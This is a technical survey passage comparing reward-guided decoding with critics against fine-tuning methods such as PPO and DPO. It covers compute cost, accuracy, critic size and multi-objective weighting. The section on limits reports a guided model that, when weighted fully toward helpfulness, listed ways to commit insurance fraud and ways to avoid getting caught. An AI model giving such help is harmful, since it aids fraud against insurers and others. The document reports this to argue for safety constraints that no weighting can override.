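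Guidance usually worked best when it covered between 20% and 80% of tokens. GPT-4o rated Qwen3-4B's replies to general instructions 7.17 out of 10 without guidance, 7.18 with guidance at every token and 7.69 with sparse guidance. On harmful requests, the corresponding scores were 6.63, 9.56 and 9.34. With Llama 3.2 3B, full and sparse guidance scored within 0.2 points of each other. The savings from sparse guidance therefore seem to come with little or no loss of quality, although each comparison covers only 100 prompts.

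If the critic scores candidates at a fraction $f$ of positions, the relative cost is

$$1 + \frac{n}{m}\big(fk + 1 - f\big)$$

The $1 - f$ term accounts for the tokens the critic doesn't score, which it must still read before it can judge later ones. It can read them in blocks, which adds little delay. In the experiments, $k$ was 10 and the critic was usually as large as the frozen model. With a critic of that size, guiding 20% of positions takes 3.8 times as much compute as generating unguided text, and guiding every position takes 11 times as much.

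The paper reports roughly 2 times the compute of ordinary generation for the sparse version and 8 times for best-of-8, which gave similar quality. Both figures are too low. The first omits the frozen model's own computation and the critic's processing of unscored tokens. The second omits scoring, which raises best-of-8 to 16 times the compute of ordinary generation. Best-of-8 still uses about four times as much compute as the sparse version, as the paper reports. For a 70B model with a 1B critic and 20 candidates, sparse guidance at the same rate reduces the compute overhead from 29% to 7%.

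The researchers also compared best-of-N with and without sparse guidance at equal quality. On an H200 GPU, adding guidance cut sampling time from 58.5 to 10.7 seconds for Qwen3-1.7B, from 85.4 to 9.1 for Qwen3-4B, and from 51.5 to 2.7 for Llama 3.2 3B. Memory use roughly doubled in each case. They processed one prompt at a time, which favours guided decoding, so the gains on a busy server could be smaller.

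### Letting a small model write the first draft

Reward-guided speculative decoding saves time by having a small model write most of the text. The small model drafts a step, such as one line of a calculation, and the critic scores it. If the score passes a threshold, the program keeps the step. Otherwise, the large frozen model writes that step.

If the small model takes 10 milliseconds per token, the large one takes 50, and the critic accepts 70% of the drafted steps, the average is $10 + 0.3 \times 50 = 25$ milliseconds per token, excluding scoring time. That is half the large model's usual time. The amount of arithmetic falls by less, because the large model must process the accepted steps before it can generate a later one. But it processes them in parallel, which is much faster than generating them one token at a time.

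The name comes from ordinary speculative decoding, in which the large model checks every drafted token and the output keeps the large model's distribution. The reward-guided version does not guarantee this. Most of its text comes from the small model, so a poor critic can make the output worse than the large model's unguided answers.

### Training: small updates, many samples

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, compared with two for reading or writing. LoRA takes about four, because it doesn't compute updates for the frozen weights. These rules of thumb give the following costs for a million tokens:

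| Work on one million tokens | Operations, in quadrillions |
|---|---|
| Fine-tune all of a 70B model | 420 |
| Train a LoRA adapter on a 70B model | 280 |
| Generate the tokens with a 70B model | 140 |
| Train a 1B critic | 6 |

Training a critic on existing texts takes a seventieth of the compute of full fine-tuning. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* describes a similar setup. Its critics learned from about 117,000 existing answers, and each critic trained within a few hours on one GPU.

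If a critic is trained on the frozen model's own rollouts, generating them takes over twenty times as much compute as training on them. The total for a million tokens is then 146 quadrillion operations, about a third of full fine-tuning. This comparison assumes both methods use the same amount of text, but the critic may need more. Zhou and colleagues sampled 16 answers for each question, while supervised fine-tuning can work with one good answer per question. With answers of equal length, the critic would take more than five times as much compute as full fine-tuning. It would still clearly take less compute than reinforcement learning on the large model, which also needs rollouts.

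A smaller critic greatly reduces the memory needed for training. A common setup uses about 16 bytes per trained weight, or 1.1 TB for a 70B model and 16 GB for a 1B critic. Sun and colleagues measured 208 GiB for training a LoRA adapter on Mixtral 8x7B and 105 GiB for training their critic with the same model frozen, which takes 90 GiB by itself. Both versions needed 92 GiB at inference.

When the critic is as large as the frozen model, these savings disappear. Training FaRMA's critic took more GPU time than fine-tuning the frozen model using DPO with LoRA, although Rashid and colleagues describe both DPO and PPO fine-tuning as needing more compute than the critic. Their training times, multiplied by the number of GPUs, come to 280 GPU-minutes for the critic and 150 for DPO on summaries, 440 and 152 on dialogue, and 356 and 223 on general instructions. Both methods used the same type of GPU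 in each comparison.

### Counting calls to the frozen model

For written critics, the frozen model's responses during training can be the largest expense. Asawa and colleagues give the example of 200 training tasks, 20 passes through them and eight pieces of advice per task:

$$200 \times 20 \times 8 = 32{,}000 \text{ calls}$$

They estimate that this would cost thousands of dollars with a leading model, so they trained their critics with cheaper models, such as GPT-4o mini, and used the leading models only after training.

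Caddie, the method of Polezhaev and colleagues, runs $G \times N$ continuations from each chosen point in a task, with $N$ continuations for each of $G$ critiques. They use $G = 16$ and $N = 1$, so 1,000 points with ten steps remaining in each continuation would take 160,000 calls to the frozen model. Five continuations per critique would raise this to 800,000. Replacing groups whose outcomes are all identical adds more calls.

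Developers can reuse training data more easily for a critic that gives scores than for one that writes advice. The scoring critic's rollouts come from the unguided frozen model, so the developer can train on them repeatedly or use them for a different critic. A critic that writes advice needs new responses on every pass, because its advice changes during training.

### BBox-Adapter's cost claims

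Sun and colleagues report that BBox-Adapter is 31.3 times cheaper to train and 1.84 times cheaper to run than GPT-3.5 fine-tuned through Microsoft's service. They compared the two on GSM8K and on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several unstated steps of reasoning. The table gives the costs in dollars.

| Method | StrategyQA: training | StrategyQA: 1,000 questions | GSM8K: training | GSM8K: 1,000 questions |
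|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, unadapted | | 0.41 | | 1.22 |
| Fine-tuned by the service | 153.00 | 7.50 | 216.50 | 28.30 |
| Critic ranks complete answers | 2.77 | 2.20 | 7.54 | 3.10 |
| Critic guides each sentence | 3.48 | 5.37 | 11.58 | 12.46 |

Each headline figure is the average of two quite different ratios. Training was 44 times cheaper on StrategyQA and 19 times on GSM8K. Running the guided model was 1.4 times cheaper on StrategyQA and 2.3 times on GSM8K.

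The saving at inference comes entirely from the service's prices. Sentence-by-sentence guidance cost 10 to 13 times as much as the unadapted model, because GPT-3.5 had to write several candidates for every sentence. Running the fine-tuned model cost even more, 18 to 23 times as much. Fine-tuning barely changes the computation per token, so an operator who runs the model on its own machines would not pay this surcharge. The inference figures count only the service's tokens and omit the cost of running the critic, which is minor because the critic is so small.

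At these prices, fine-tuning never becomes cheaper than using a critic, because it costs more both to train and to run. If the fine-tuned model cost the same to run as the unadapted one, fine-tuning would become cheaper than sentence-by-sentence guidance after about 30,000 StrategyQA questions or 18,000 GSM8K questions. It would become cheaper than a critic that only ranks complete answers after about 84,000 StrategyQA questions or 111,000 GSM8K questions.

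### When does fine-tuning become cheaper?

The same calculation works for operators who run their own models, with operations in place of dollars. Let $C_{\text{tune}}$ and $C_{\text{critic}}$ be the operations needed for each kind of training, and let $w$ be the number of weights in the critic. Guidance adds $2kw$ operations per generated token, so fine-tuning becomes cheaper after

$$T^* = \frac{C_{\text{tune}} - C_{\text{critic}}}{2kw}$$

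tokens. If $C_{\text{critic}}$ is the larger of the two, fine-tuning is cheaper from the start.

The table gives the number of generated tokens at which fine-tuning starts to use less total compute than the critic. The figures are for a 70B frozen model, a 1B critic and 10 million tokens of training text for each method, assuming that the operator merges any adapter into the model.

| Fine-tuning method | Critic's training text | 20 candidates | Whole vocabulary in one pass |
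|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Existing | 104 million | 2.1 billion |
| Full | Rollouts | 69 million | 1.4 billion |
| LoRA | Existing | 69 million | 1.4 billion |
| LoRA | Rollouts | 34 million | 670 million |

At 500 tokens per reply, the lowest figure is about 67,000 replies and the highest about 4 million. A popular service could generate 67,000 replies in a day, while a tool for one department might never generate that many. A critic that scores the whole vocabulary in one pass uses less compute than fine-tuning for about twenty times as much text as a critic that scores candidates one at a time, provided it steers as well.

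The result also depends heavily on the amount of training data. If the critic needs three times as many rollout tokens as the LoRA adapter needs training tokens, training alone takes 4.4 quintillion operations for the critic and 2.8 quintillion for the adapter, so fine-tuning uses less total compute from the first reply onward.

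## How does a guided model compare with a fine-tuned one in accuracy?

Guided models have matched or beaten models fine-tuned with PPO and DPO in several experiments, most of which were done in 2023 and 2024 on small models. Fewer researchers have compared guidance with current reinforcement learning. In a translation test, training the model directly worked better than training an adviser to guide it. On multi-step questions, the results were too close to show which method was better, but combining them worked much better than using either alone.

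### One target, two ways to reach it

In theory, guidance and fine-tuning can give identical results. PPO with a KL penalty and guided decoding with the soft value both maximise the expected reward minus η times the KL divergence, so they have the same ideal distribution over answers. DPO's loss is derived from the formula for that distribution. Fine-tuning stores an approximation of the distribution in the model's weights, while guidance adjusts the frozen model's probabilities during decoding. If one is more accurate in practice, the difference must come from the training, the data, the compute or the size of the trained network.

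Few comparisons hold model size, compute and training data equal. A 7B model with a 7B critic has twice the weights of a fine-tuned 7B model and uses more compute per token. The training data can also differ, since critics are often trained on a reward model's scores for newly generated answers, while ordinary DPO uses a fixed set of preference pairs.

### Comparisons with PPO, DPO and IPO

Han and colleagues tested VAS against PPO and DPO with Llama 2 7B on dialogue. GPT-4 preferred the VAS replies to DPO's 55% of the time. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations on subjects such as maths and the humanities, the starting model scored 3.38 out of 10, the DPO model 3.91 and the guided model 4.29. VAS also beat PPO on dialogue, but that result is much less informative because PPO training was still unstable after the researchers had tried three well-known implementations and more than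 20 hyperparameter searches. The difficulty of running PPO is a practical point in favour of critics, but a well-trained PPO model might have done better.

PPO did train on the summarisation task. GPT-4 chose the VAS summaries over PPO's 65% of the time when judging whether every statement came from the source, 59% for covering the main ideas, and 56% for conciseness. PPO earned a higher reward than VAS on conciseness even though GPT-4 chose its summaries less often, which is a sign of over-optimisation. Han and colleagues also gave the PPO model a tree search that used as much compute as VAS. This reduced VAS's average win rate from 60% to 57%, so extra compute explains only a small part of its lead.

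Mudgal and colleagues made the training data more equal by using online versions of DPO and IPO, a variant of DPO with different regularisation. In these versions, the model keeps generating new answers during training and learns from their rewards. At equal KL divergence, blockwise CD beat PPO and IPO by a wide margin on dialogue and beat IPO on summaries, as judged by a larger language model. It did not match best-of-N on either task. Guiding single tokens improved dialogue only a little, so the gain there depended on choosing among several samples.

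Blockwise CD samples several blocks, so it is fairer to compare it with a fine-tuned model that also gets several attempts. With answer length as the reward, blockwise CD still beat a DPO model combined with best-of-N when both used 4, 8 or 16 samples, and its lead grew with the number of samples. On dialogue, the researchers applied blockwise CD and best-of-4 to a DPO model, and the two did about equally well. For this harder reward, guiding the model mid-answer produced no better quality than ranking finished answers with an ordinary reward model.

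Xu and colleagues made the most even comparison with DPO. They trained GenARM's critic and a DPO model from the same LLaMA-7B on the same preference pairs, using LoRA and one pass over the data for each. The table shows GPT-4's verdicts on replies to 300 prompts, as percentages.

| Guidance method | Beats DPO | Ties | Loses to DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenARM | 48 | 7 | 45 |
| CARDS | 38 | 8 | 54 |
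| Transfer-Q | 31 | 5 | 64 |
| ARGS | 24 | 5 | 71 |

GenARM led DPO by about nine prompts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other three methods, which apply an ordinary reward model to unfinished text, clearly lost.

A draw between GenARM and DPO makes sense mathematically. Both fit the Bradley-Terry loss to a reward written in terms of log-probabilities. Up to a constant for each prompt, DPO's reward is

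$$r(x,y) = \eta \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

which means that the DPO model is the frozen model multiplied by a learned factor. GenARM's critic learns the factor by itself, and the program does the multiplication during decoding.

### Against current reinforcement learning

Researchers can compare a critic that writes advice with direct training only if they have the frozen model's weights. Asawa and colleagues made this comparison with Qwen2.5 7B on translation from Kalamang. They trained the 7B model itself in one run and a 3B critic to advise it in another, with the same hyperparameters and 20 passes through the data. The model's score for similarity to a reference translation was 31.17 at the start, 42.38 after direct training and 38.98 with the critic. The critic achieved 70% of the gain from direct training with fewer than half as many trained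 weights.

The test set had only 50 sentences, and neither method had finished improving. The score from direct training rose quickly and then flattened, while the score with the critic climbed steadily, so longer training might have narrowed the gap. Using the same hyperparameters for both methods also doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, since a 3B critic and a 7B translation model may need different settings.

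GPT-4o mini with a trained 7B critic scored 45.8, higher than the directly trained Qwen model. GPT-4o mini alone scored only two points higher than Qwen, so the larger critic may account for part of the difference.

Polezhaev and colleagues made a similar comparison for agents in 2026. They trained the Qwen3-4B agent on MuSiQue questions until its performance levelled off, using DAPO, a recent variant of GRPO that they also used for the critics. They then froze the agent and trained a new critic for it. The table gives success rates in per cent.

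| Agent | Critic | Passages supplied | Wikipedia search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 21.56 | 10.38 |
| Original | Trained with original agent | 46.88 | 21.13 |
| Directly trained | None | 49.69 | 19.69 |
| Directly trained | Trained with original agent | 51.69 | 24.44 |
| Directly trained | Trained with directly trained agent | 63.56 | 23.38 |

With supplied passages, guiding the original agent with a critic achieved 90% of the gain from direct training. The standard errors are almost 3 points, so the remaining difference could be due to chance. With Wikipedia search, the guided agent was slightly more accurate, but it had an advantage because its critic had trained on Wikipedia search, whereas the directly trained agent had trained only with supplied passages.

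The guided system also had more parameters in total, since its critic was as large as the agent. Polezhaev and colleagues say they weren't trying to outperform direct training. Their results give no reason to prefer a critic on accuracy alone when an operator can train the agent.

Few studies compare scoring critics with current reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues found that Q♯ raised 8B models' scores on MATH by about two or three points, but their maths results include no fine-tuned models. Direct training can bring much larger gains on maths. Manvi and colleagues used it to roughly triple a 1.7B model's score on AIME 2025. The models and problems differ too much to show which method is more accurate, but nothing in the Q♯ results suggests that a small scoring critic could replace that kind of training.

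### Guiding a model that has already been fine-tuned

Adding a new critic to the directly trained MuSiQue agent raised success by 13.9 points, even though further training of the agent had stopped helping. The original agent's critic added only 2.0 points, probably because its advice dealt with mistakes the trained agent no longer made. With Wikipedia search, the older critic added 4.8 points and the newer one 3.7, a difference too small to rank them.

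The reason the new critic helped so much is less clear. The agent's instructions limited its reasoning to 60 words per turn, and its training capped each turn at 128 tokens, while a critique could be up to 512 tokens long. Some of the gain might therefore come from having more room to reason about the search. Pairing the trained agent with an untrained critic, or letting the agent write longer reasoning itself, would help test this, but the experiment included neither control.

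Scoring critics can also be combined with fine-tuning. Mudgal and colleagues applied their CD critic to a DPO model whose answers it had never seen in training. On dialogue, the combination was slightly better than CD alone at higher divergences. It also needed fewer samples. At a total KL divergence of about 5, choosing among 8 blocks from the DPO model worked about as well as choosing among 32 from the original model, because DPO had already supplied half of the divergence and the critic only had to add the rest.

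### The star-graph shortcut

The strongest case for guidance over fine-tuning comes from the star-graph puzzle, in which the model has to pick the branch that leads to a given goal. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on 200,000 random graphs with their correct paths. The models reached nearly perfect accuracy on the training graphs, but on new graphs they guessed the first step, so they were right one time in five when there were five branches.

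Ordinary next-token training encourages this shortcut. At each position, the model is given the correct path so far and has to predict the next point. After the first step, it can do this by looking up which point is connected to the last one. Only the first step requires working out which branch leads to the goal, and a model that guesses that step still gets every other token right.

The researchers then tried to repair the models using another 200,000 graphs. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, used a reward of 1 for a correct path and −0.1 for a wrong one. DPO and its variant RPO used pairs of one correct path and one shortcut path. The Q♯ and CD critics learned from the same pairs, with a reward of 1 for the correct path and 0 for the shortcut. REINFORCE and RPO left accuracy at or below the guessing rate. DPO lowered the probabilities of both paths in each pair, and its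 accuracy fell to zero on two of the three graph sizes. Guidance with either critic brought accuracy close to 100%.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model has difficulty unlearning the shortcut once it has learned it. The critic's task may also be easier to learn. Near the end of a path, the critic can easily tell whether the goal comes next, and for each earlier prefix it makes the same judgement from one step further back. The critic can then correct the model by changing the probabilities of a single token.

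This result shows that a critic can fix a fault that some fine-tuning methods leave in place, but it is weak evidence that fine-tuning in general can't fix such faults. The models were small and had trained only on this puzzle, which has one decisive token, and the correct first step was always among the likely ones. REINFORCE also used a learning rate one tenth as high as the critic's, which could have made the shortcut harder to remove. Direct training more than doubled the MuSiQue agent's success rate, so reinforcement learning can change how a model approaches a task. The fault isn't inherent in the network either, since other researchers have solved the puzzle during pretraining by having the model predict the path backwards as well as forwards.

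### Choosing what the model can already write

A scoring critic multiplies the frozen model's probabilities, so it has little to work with when the right answer is extremely unlikely. For a reward of one or zero and an exact soft-value critic, guidance changes the frozen model's success rate $p_0$ to

$$p = \frac{p_0\,e^{1/\eta}}{p_0\,e^{1/\eta} + 1 - p_0}$$

At η = 0.1, a success rate of 0.1% becomes 96%, but a rate of one in a million becomes only 2.2%. Stronger guidance could raise the 2.2% further, because language models almost never give a token a probability of exactly zero. A real critic would have trouble achieving this, because the token it needs may be missing from the shortlist and its training data may contain no successful answers.

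When training Q♯, Zhou and colleagues discarded every question on which the frozen model's 16 answers were all correct or all wrong. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time has only a 15% chance of getting at least one correct answer in 16, so most such problems were left out of the critic's training. Reinforcement learning also starts with few successes on these problems, but the model improves as it trains, so problems that were too hard at first can start to produce useful rewards.

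Written advice can add missing information to the frozen model's input. Suppose a reply about a late parcel must include a ten-digit order number that isn't in the model's input. The chance of guessing it is one in ten billion. If a written critic has the number and includes it in its advice, the frozen model only has to copy it. A scoring critic that had the number could make the model produce it one digit at a time, but this would add about 23 to the KL divergence, and the critic would in effect be writing the number itself. The Kalamang critic is a more realistic case, since reweighting wouldn't reliably produce a translation of a word the frozen model hadn't learned.

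The GPT-3.5 experiment by Han and colleagues fits this account. With a worked example in the prompt, guidance raised success from 62.8% to 84.5%, eliminating 58% of the failures. With only a description of the software tools, it raised success from 17.4% to 27.9%, eliminating 13% of the failures. The example probably made the tokens of a correct call likely enough to appear among the five that the critic could reweight.

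### How large does the critic need to be?

A critic can be much smaller than the model it guides and still improve accuracy. Zhou and colleagues used critics with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters to guide models with 70 billion parameters on 500 MATH problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Frozen model and method | Unguided | 1B critic | 3B critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, one answer | 45.6 | 46.4 | 46.7 |
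| Llama 3 70B, vote over eight | 55.6 | 55.5 | 55.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, one answer | 60.6 | 63.1 | 64.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, vote over eight | 69.0 | 72.5 | 72.7 |

With Llama 3.1, the 1B critic added 2.5 points, nearly as much as it added to the 8B version. With Llama 3, the gains were tiny and disappeared with voting over eight answers. Tripling the critic's size added at most one point. A single score on a test of this length has a sampling error of about two points, so the results don't show whether the larger critic was better.

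A small guided model can sometimes come close to a large unguided one if it gets more attempts. Llama 3.1 8B with a 1B critic reached 60.1% by voting over eight answers, close to the 70B model's 60.6% from one answer. Most of the gain came from voting, since the unguided 8B model reached 57.0% the same way.

Critic size made a more visible difference in dialogue. Han and colleagues replaced their usual critic with a 1B Pythia model to guide Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 preferred the guided replies to the unguided model's 68% of the time, but larger critics did better. Han and colleagues didn't report how this small critic compared with DPO, so the 55% win rate over DPO may not hold for it.

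Xu and colleagues used a 7B critic to guide frozen Tulu 2 models of three sizes, and compared each guided model with a DPO version of the same size. Guidance beat DPO at 7B and nearly matched it at 13B. At 70B, guidance was less accurate than DPO, achieving just over 70% of its improvement, but the critic had only a tenth as many trainable weights.

Few experiments have tested how size affects critics that give written guidance. Polezhaev and colleagues trained only 4B critics. On the Kalamang task, Asawa and colleagues also tried an 8B Llama critic with GPT-4o mini. It raised the score to 42.5, compared with 45.8 for the slightly smaller Qwen critic, so the starting model can matter more than a small difference in size.

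## How finely can a critic control what the model writes?

A critic gives graded control over qualities such as length and formality, because an operator can change the guidance strength for each request without retraining. Adding the scores of several critics has worked fairly well in tests, but under strong guidance this method can miss answers that would satisfy all the critics.

### Changing the strength

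Suppose the shop wants formal replies for some customers. The frozen model opens a reply with "Hey" 80% of the time and "Dear" 20%, and a formality critic scores "Hey" 0.3 and "Dear" 0.8. Guidance multiplies the odds of "Dear" by $e^{0.5/\eta}$.

| Guidance strength, 1/η | Odds of "Dear" multiplied by | Probability of "Dear" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 29% |
| 4 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 10 | 148 | 97% |

The text doesn't change in proportion to the strength. Most of the change here happens below 10, and doubling the strength to 20 adds less than three percentage points. The same critic can also make replies more casual if the strength is negative. At −4, the probability of "Dear" falls to 3%.

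For a single token, more strength never lowers the expected score, because the rate of change is a variance:

$$\frac{d}{d(1/\eta)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[Q] = \mathrm{Var}_{\pi}(Q) \ge 0$$

The same holds for whole answers if the critic supplies the correct soft value at each strength, but it can fail if the critic supplies average rewards. In Zhou and colleagues' tree with a safe branch and a risky one, using average rewards earns 0.44 at a strength of 10 but only 0.17 at 50, even though the critic is exact.

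Han and colleagues tested this kind of control with VAS on a Llama 2 7B model that they had fine-tuned to follow instructions. They asked the model for one-paragraph explanations of topics such as data compression and fruit wines, and used 15,000 topics to train one critic for formality and another for brevity. A small classifier supplied the formality reward, and the brevity reward depended only on the number of tokens. Each increase in the brevity critic's strength reduced the average word count.

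The evidence on formality is a set of examples. At low strength, the explanation of data compression opened with a joke and an apology for it, and at high strength it read like a textbook. Length is unusually easy to control because the critic has access to the length of the text so far. The experiment shows that average length changes smoothly, but not how far a single reply may be from the length an operator wanted.

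Han and colleagues say that PPO can't offer this control because each setting needs a newly trained model. An operator who keeps both the fine-tuned model and the original can get similar control by mixing their token log-probabilities in different proportions, but this requires running two large models.

### Adding the scores of several critics

With several critics, the program multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results:

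$$\pi(z \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid s)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\eta}\sum_i w_i\,Q_i(s,z)\Big)$$

The weights can differ between users, and a negative weight discourages a quality. Because critics score on different scales, a weight isn't a critic's percentage share of the influence. When Xu and colleagues combined two GenARM critics, they varied the helpfulness weight between 0 and 1 and the harmlessness weight between 0 and 5.

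When Mudgal and colleagues used a critic to choose blocks of text for helpfulness and harmlessness, the replies also got longer. They countered this with a weighted sum that gave length a negative weight. This kept the replies at their original length, but the replies then won fewer comparisons with those of the unguided model.

Some loss is expected whenever two scores are correlated. Suppose the scores for helpfulness and length follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5, and the program picks the best of several blocks by a weighted sum that leaves the average length unchanged. The gain in the helpfulness score is then $\sqrt{1 - 0.5^2} \approx 87\%$ of what it would be without the restriction. At a correlation of 0.9, it is 44%. The judge was another language model, so it may also have rated replies higher just for being longer. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

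Han and colleagues gave equal weight to three critics for summaries: one for whether the source supports every statement, one for covering the main ideas, and one for conciseness. They compared their method, VAS, with two ways of fine-tuning a model for all three qualities. Multi-objective PPO trains one model on the combined reward, while Rewarded Soup trains a separate PPO model for each reward and averages the models' parameters. VAS achieved higher rewards than either without giving up any of the three qualities.

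The PPO model was unstable during training, switching between favouring one reward and favouring another. It reached a reasonable balance partway through, then collapsed on one of the qualities by the end. A checkpoint saved at the right moment would have been a much better baseline. The comparison also covers only equal weights, so it doesn't show how well VAS follows a user who cares mostly about one quality.

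Xu and colleagues varied the weights on two critics, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, that guided Alpaca 7B. GPT-4 judged the replies to 500 prompts. Across the range of weights, the guided model offered better combinations of the two qualities than Rewarded Soup and about the same as reinforcement learning on the combined reward, which needs a new training run for each set of weights. With equal weights, the model responded to a question about how to post a tweet that looks like the president's by advising against impersonation and suggesting a parody account.

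### When is adding exact?

If the total reward is $w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2$, the average rewards add exactly:

$$\mathbb{E}[w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2] = w_1\,\mathbb{E}[r_1] + w_2\,\mathbb{E}[r_2]$$

Two accurate critics of the CD or VAS type therefore give the same combined score as one critic trained on the total. Mudgal and colleagues conclude that combining critics solves the multi-objective problem with no further training. This is true of their objective for a single token. It isn't true of the objective for whole answers, where the right score is the soft value of the total:

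$$Q^* = \eta \ln \mathbb{E}\big[\,e^{(w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2)/\eta}\,\big]$$

The appendix to *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) derives this exponential average for any reward function, so a weighted sum of rewards can replace a single reward. However, adding up the exponential averages of the individual rewards does not give the exponential average of their sum.

Suppose the shop wants replies that are polite and short, with a reward of 1 for each quality. After "is", half of the frozen model's completions are polite and short, and the other half are neither. After "will", half are polite but long, and half are short but rude. Each critic predicts a 50% chance of success after either word. The table gives the combined scores at η = 0.1, with equal starting odds for the two words.

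| Combined score | "is" | "will" | Probability of "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of average rewards | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Sum of separate soft values | 1.86 | 1.86 | 50% |
| Soft value of the total | 1.93 | 1.00 | over 99.9% |

Only "is" can lead to a reply that satisfies both requirements, and strong guidance later in the reply would lead the model to that reply. The separate critics can't detect this, however accurate they are, because neither has information about which completions earn the other's reward. This limitation matters much less under weak guidance, such as η = 1, where the correct probability of "is" is 61%.

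Soft values add if the two weighted rewards vary independently among the completions. Otherwise, under weak guidance, the sum is off by roughly the covariance of the weighted rewards divided by η. It is too low where the rewards tend to occur together and too high where one tends to exclude the other, so adding hides conflicts between objectives. Doubling a reward also doesn't double its soft value, so a critic trained with one weight on its reward gives the wrong score when that weight changes.

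GenARM's critics have a similar limitation. Their rewards for complete answers add exactly, but GenARM drops a factor when it works one token at a time, and any conflict between the critics would appear in that factor.

Anyone ranking finished answers can add the rewards without this problem. Adding is also reasonable when guidance is weak or the objectives seldom interact. When guidance is strong and the reward weights rarely change, training one critic on the total reward is better. A developer who has stored each rollout's separate rewards can do this by relabeling the existing rollouts. If users choose their own weights, the critic has to take them as an input.

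### One critic for many sets of weights

Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, train a single GenARM-style critic that receives the user's weights. PARM puts a small square matrix, $W$, between the two thin matrices of a LoRA adapter:

$$\theta(w) = \theta_0 + c\,B\,W(w)\,A$$

where $c$ is a fixed scale. One part of $W$ is the same for everyone, and a single linear layer computes the other part from the weights. In the experiments, that part had only 16 entries, so changing a user's preferences changes very little of the critic.

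In each training step, PARM's program draws random weights, computes the Bradley-Terry loss for each objective, and minimises the weighted sum. With enough data and a flexible network, the critic learns the weighted average of the objectives' preference probabilities rather than a weighted sum of their rewards. Suppose answer A is more helpful in 99% of judgements but more harmless in only 30%. With equal weights, PARM's training target is a 65% preference for A, while adding the two Bradley-Terry rewards gives 87%. A very strong preference on one objective therefore counts for less in PARM than it would if the rewards were added.

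*UniARM* starts from a description of each objective in words. The critic's embedding layer turns each description into a vector, and the program averages the vectors using the user's weights. The result sets a scale $a$ and a shift $b$ for each of the critic's internal features $h$:

$$\tilde h = (1 + a)\odot h + b$$

with $\odot$ meaning multiplication entry by entry. Training also includes pairs labelled by the weighted total of the rewards, which teaches the critic about the compromise itself. Removing this part lowered both of the paper's measures.

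Those measures are hypervolume and mean inner product. Hypervolume is the area (or volume, with three objectives) of the outcomes that at least one set of weights matches or beats. It is high when the weights produce a wide range of good compromises. The mean inner product is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by the user's weight for it, averaged over many sets of weights. A high value means the text scores well on what users asked for.

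*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) later used PARM and separate GenARM critics as baselines for its own method, CAGE. All three papers used helpfulness and harmlessness critics to guide Alpaca 7B. Each cell below gives hypervolume, then mean inner product.

| Tested by | Separate critics | PARM | UniARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 99.3 / 0.80 | 113.4 / 2.59 | |
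| *UniARM* | 97.7 / 1.78 | 109.0 / 2.75 | 129.2 / 3.58 |
| Chen and colleagues | 110.7 / 0.51 | 102.6 / 0.50 | |

PARM beat separate critics in the first two papers and narrowly lost to them in the third. When Chen and colleagues guided a 65-billion-parameter Alpaca instead, PARM lost by more, with a hypervolume of 222 against 262. These results don't settle whether a single critic gives better control than separate ones, and UniARM's lead comes from its own developers' tests. All of these scores come from reward models, so they don't show what users would notice.

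The savings are clearer, though smaller than the "k× faster" inference that Lin and colleagues claim for k objectives. With three objectives, PARM's adapter had 1.5 million trained weights and three separate adapters had 4.6 million, a difference of a few megabytes. When 1.1-billion-parameter critics guided a 7-billion-parameter model, generating 512 tokens took 39 seconds with a single critic instead of 48 with three. The frozen model does most of the computation, so removing two small critics saves only a fifth of the time. In *UniARM*'s test, where 7-billion-parameter critics guided a 13-billion-parameter model, using a single critic cut the time for 128 tokens from 18.6 seconds to 8.7.

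Chen and colleagues object to weighted sums, arguing that they can ignore conflicts between objectives. Their method, CAGE, sets how much of each objective's weighted score to apply at a token, given the amounts for the others, and repeats this until the amounts stop changing. But their theorem shows that the result still maximises the weighted sum of the scores, with a larger KL penalty and an extra penalty for making any token much less likely. CAGE more than doubled the hypervolume on the Alpaca 7B test, to 261. With three objectives and a different frozen model, it raised the hypervolume only from 7.17 to 7.26.

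### Limits that no weight should override

A weighted sum lets a high score on one objective make up for a low score on another, but some requirements shouldn't be traded off this way. When Lin and colleagues gave helpfulness all the weight, the guided model answered a request for help with insurance fraud by listing ways to commit it. When they gave harmlessness all the weight, it refused. With equal weights, it mixed the two, offering steps to reduce the risk of getting caught that began with making sure every claim was accurate.

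*Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control* distinguishes objectives that users may trade off from constraints that should stay fixed. An operator choosing among finished answers can apply this distinction by discarding every answer that a safety critic rejects, then ranking the rest by the user's weighting of the objectives. This filter is only as reliable as the safety critic, but it prevents helpfulness from outweighing a rejection.

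### Numbers or written instructions?

An operator can request a specific result with an instruction such as "reply in about 50 words", but a guidance strength of 4 only pushes the output in a direction. The operator has to measure the effect of each strength, and measure it again for a new critic or frozen model. A critic can steer replies toward 50 words if its reward is highest at that length, but a different target needs a different reward.

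Han and colleagues argue that finding a prompt that produces exactly the right degree of a quality can take a lot of time and computation. This is plausible for an instruction like "slightly more formal than usual", which a model may follow differently from one request to the next. Han and colleagues present guidance as an addition to prompting, and their length test doesn't include a prompt that specifies a number of words. The test therefore doesn't show that a critic controls length more precisely than an instruction would.

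Instructions are much easier to extend to new preferences than critics are. *MATO* (2026) gives numerical weights to objectives written in ordinary language, such as "explain concepts for a beginner". It points out that guidance with token-level critics requires training one for each preference, which takes a lot of training as users' preferences change. UniARM describes objectives in words, which might eventually reduce the training needed, but its main tests use only objectives that the critic was trained on.

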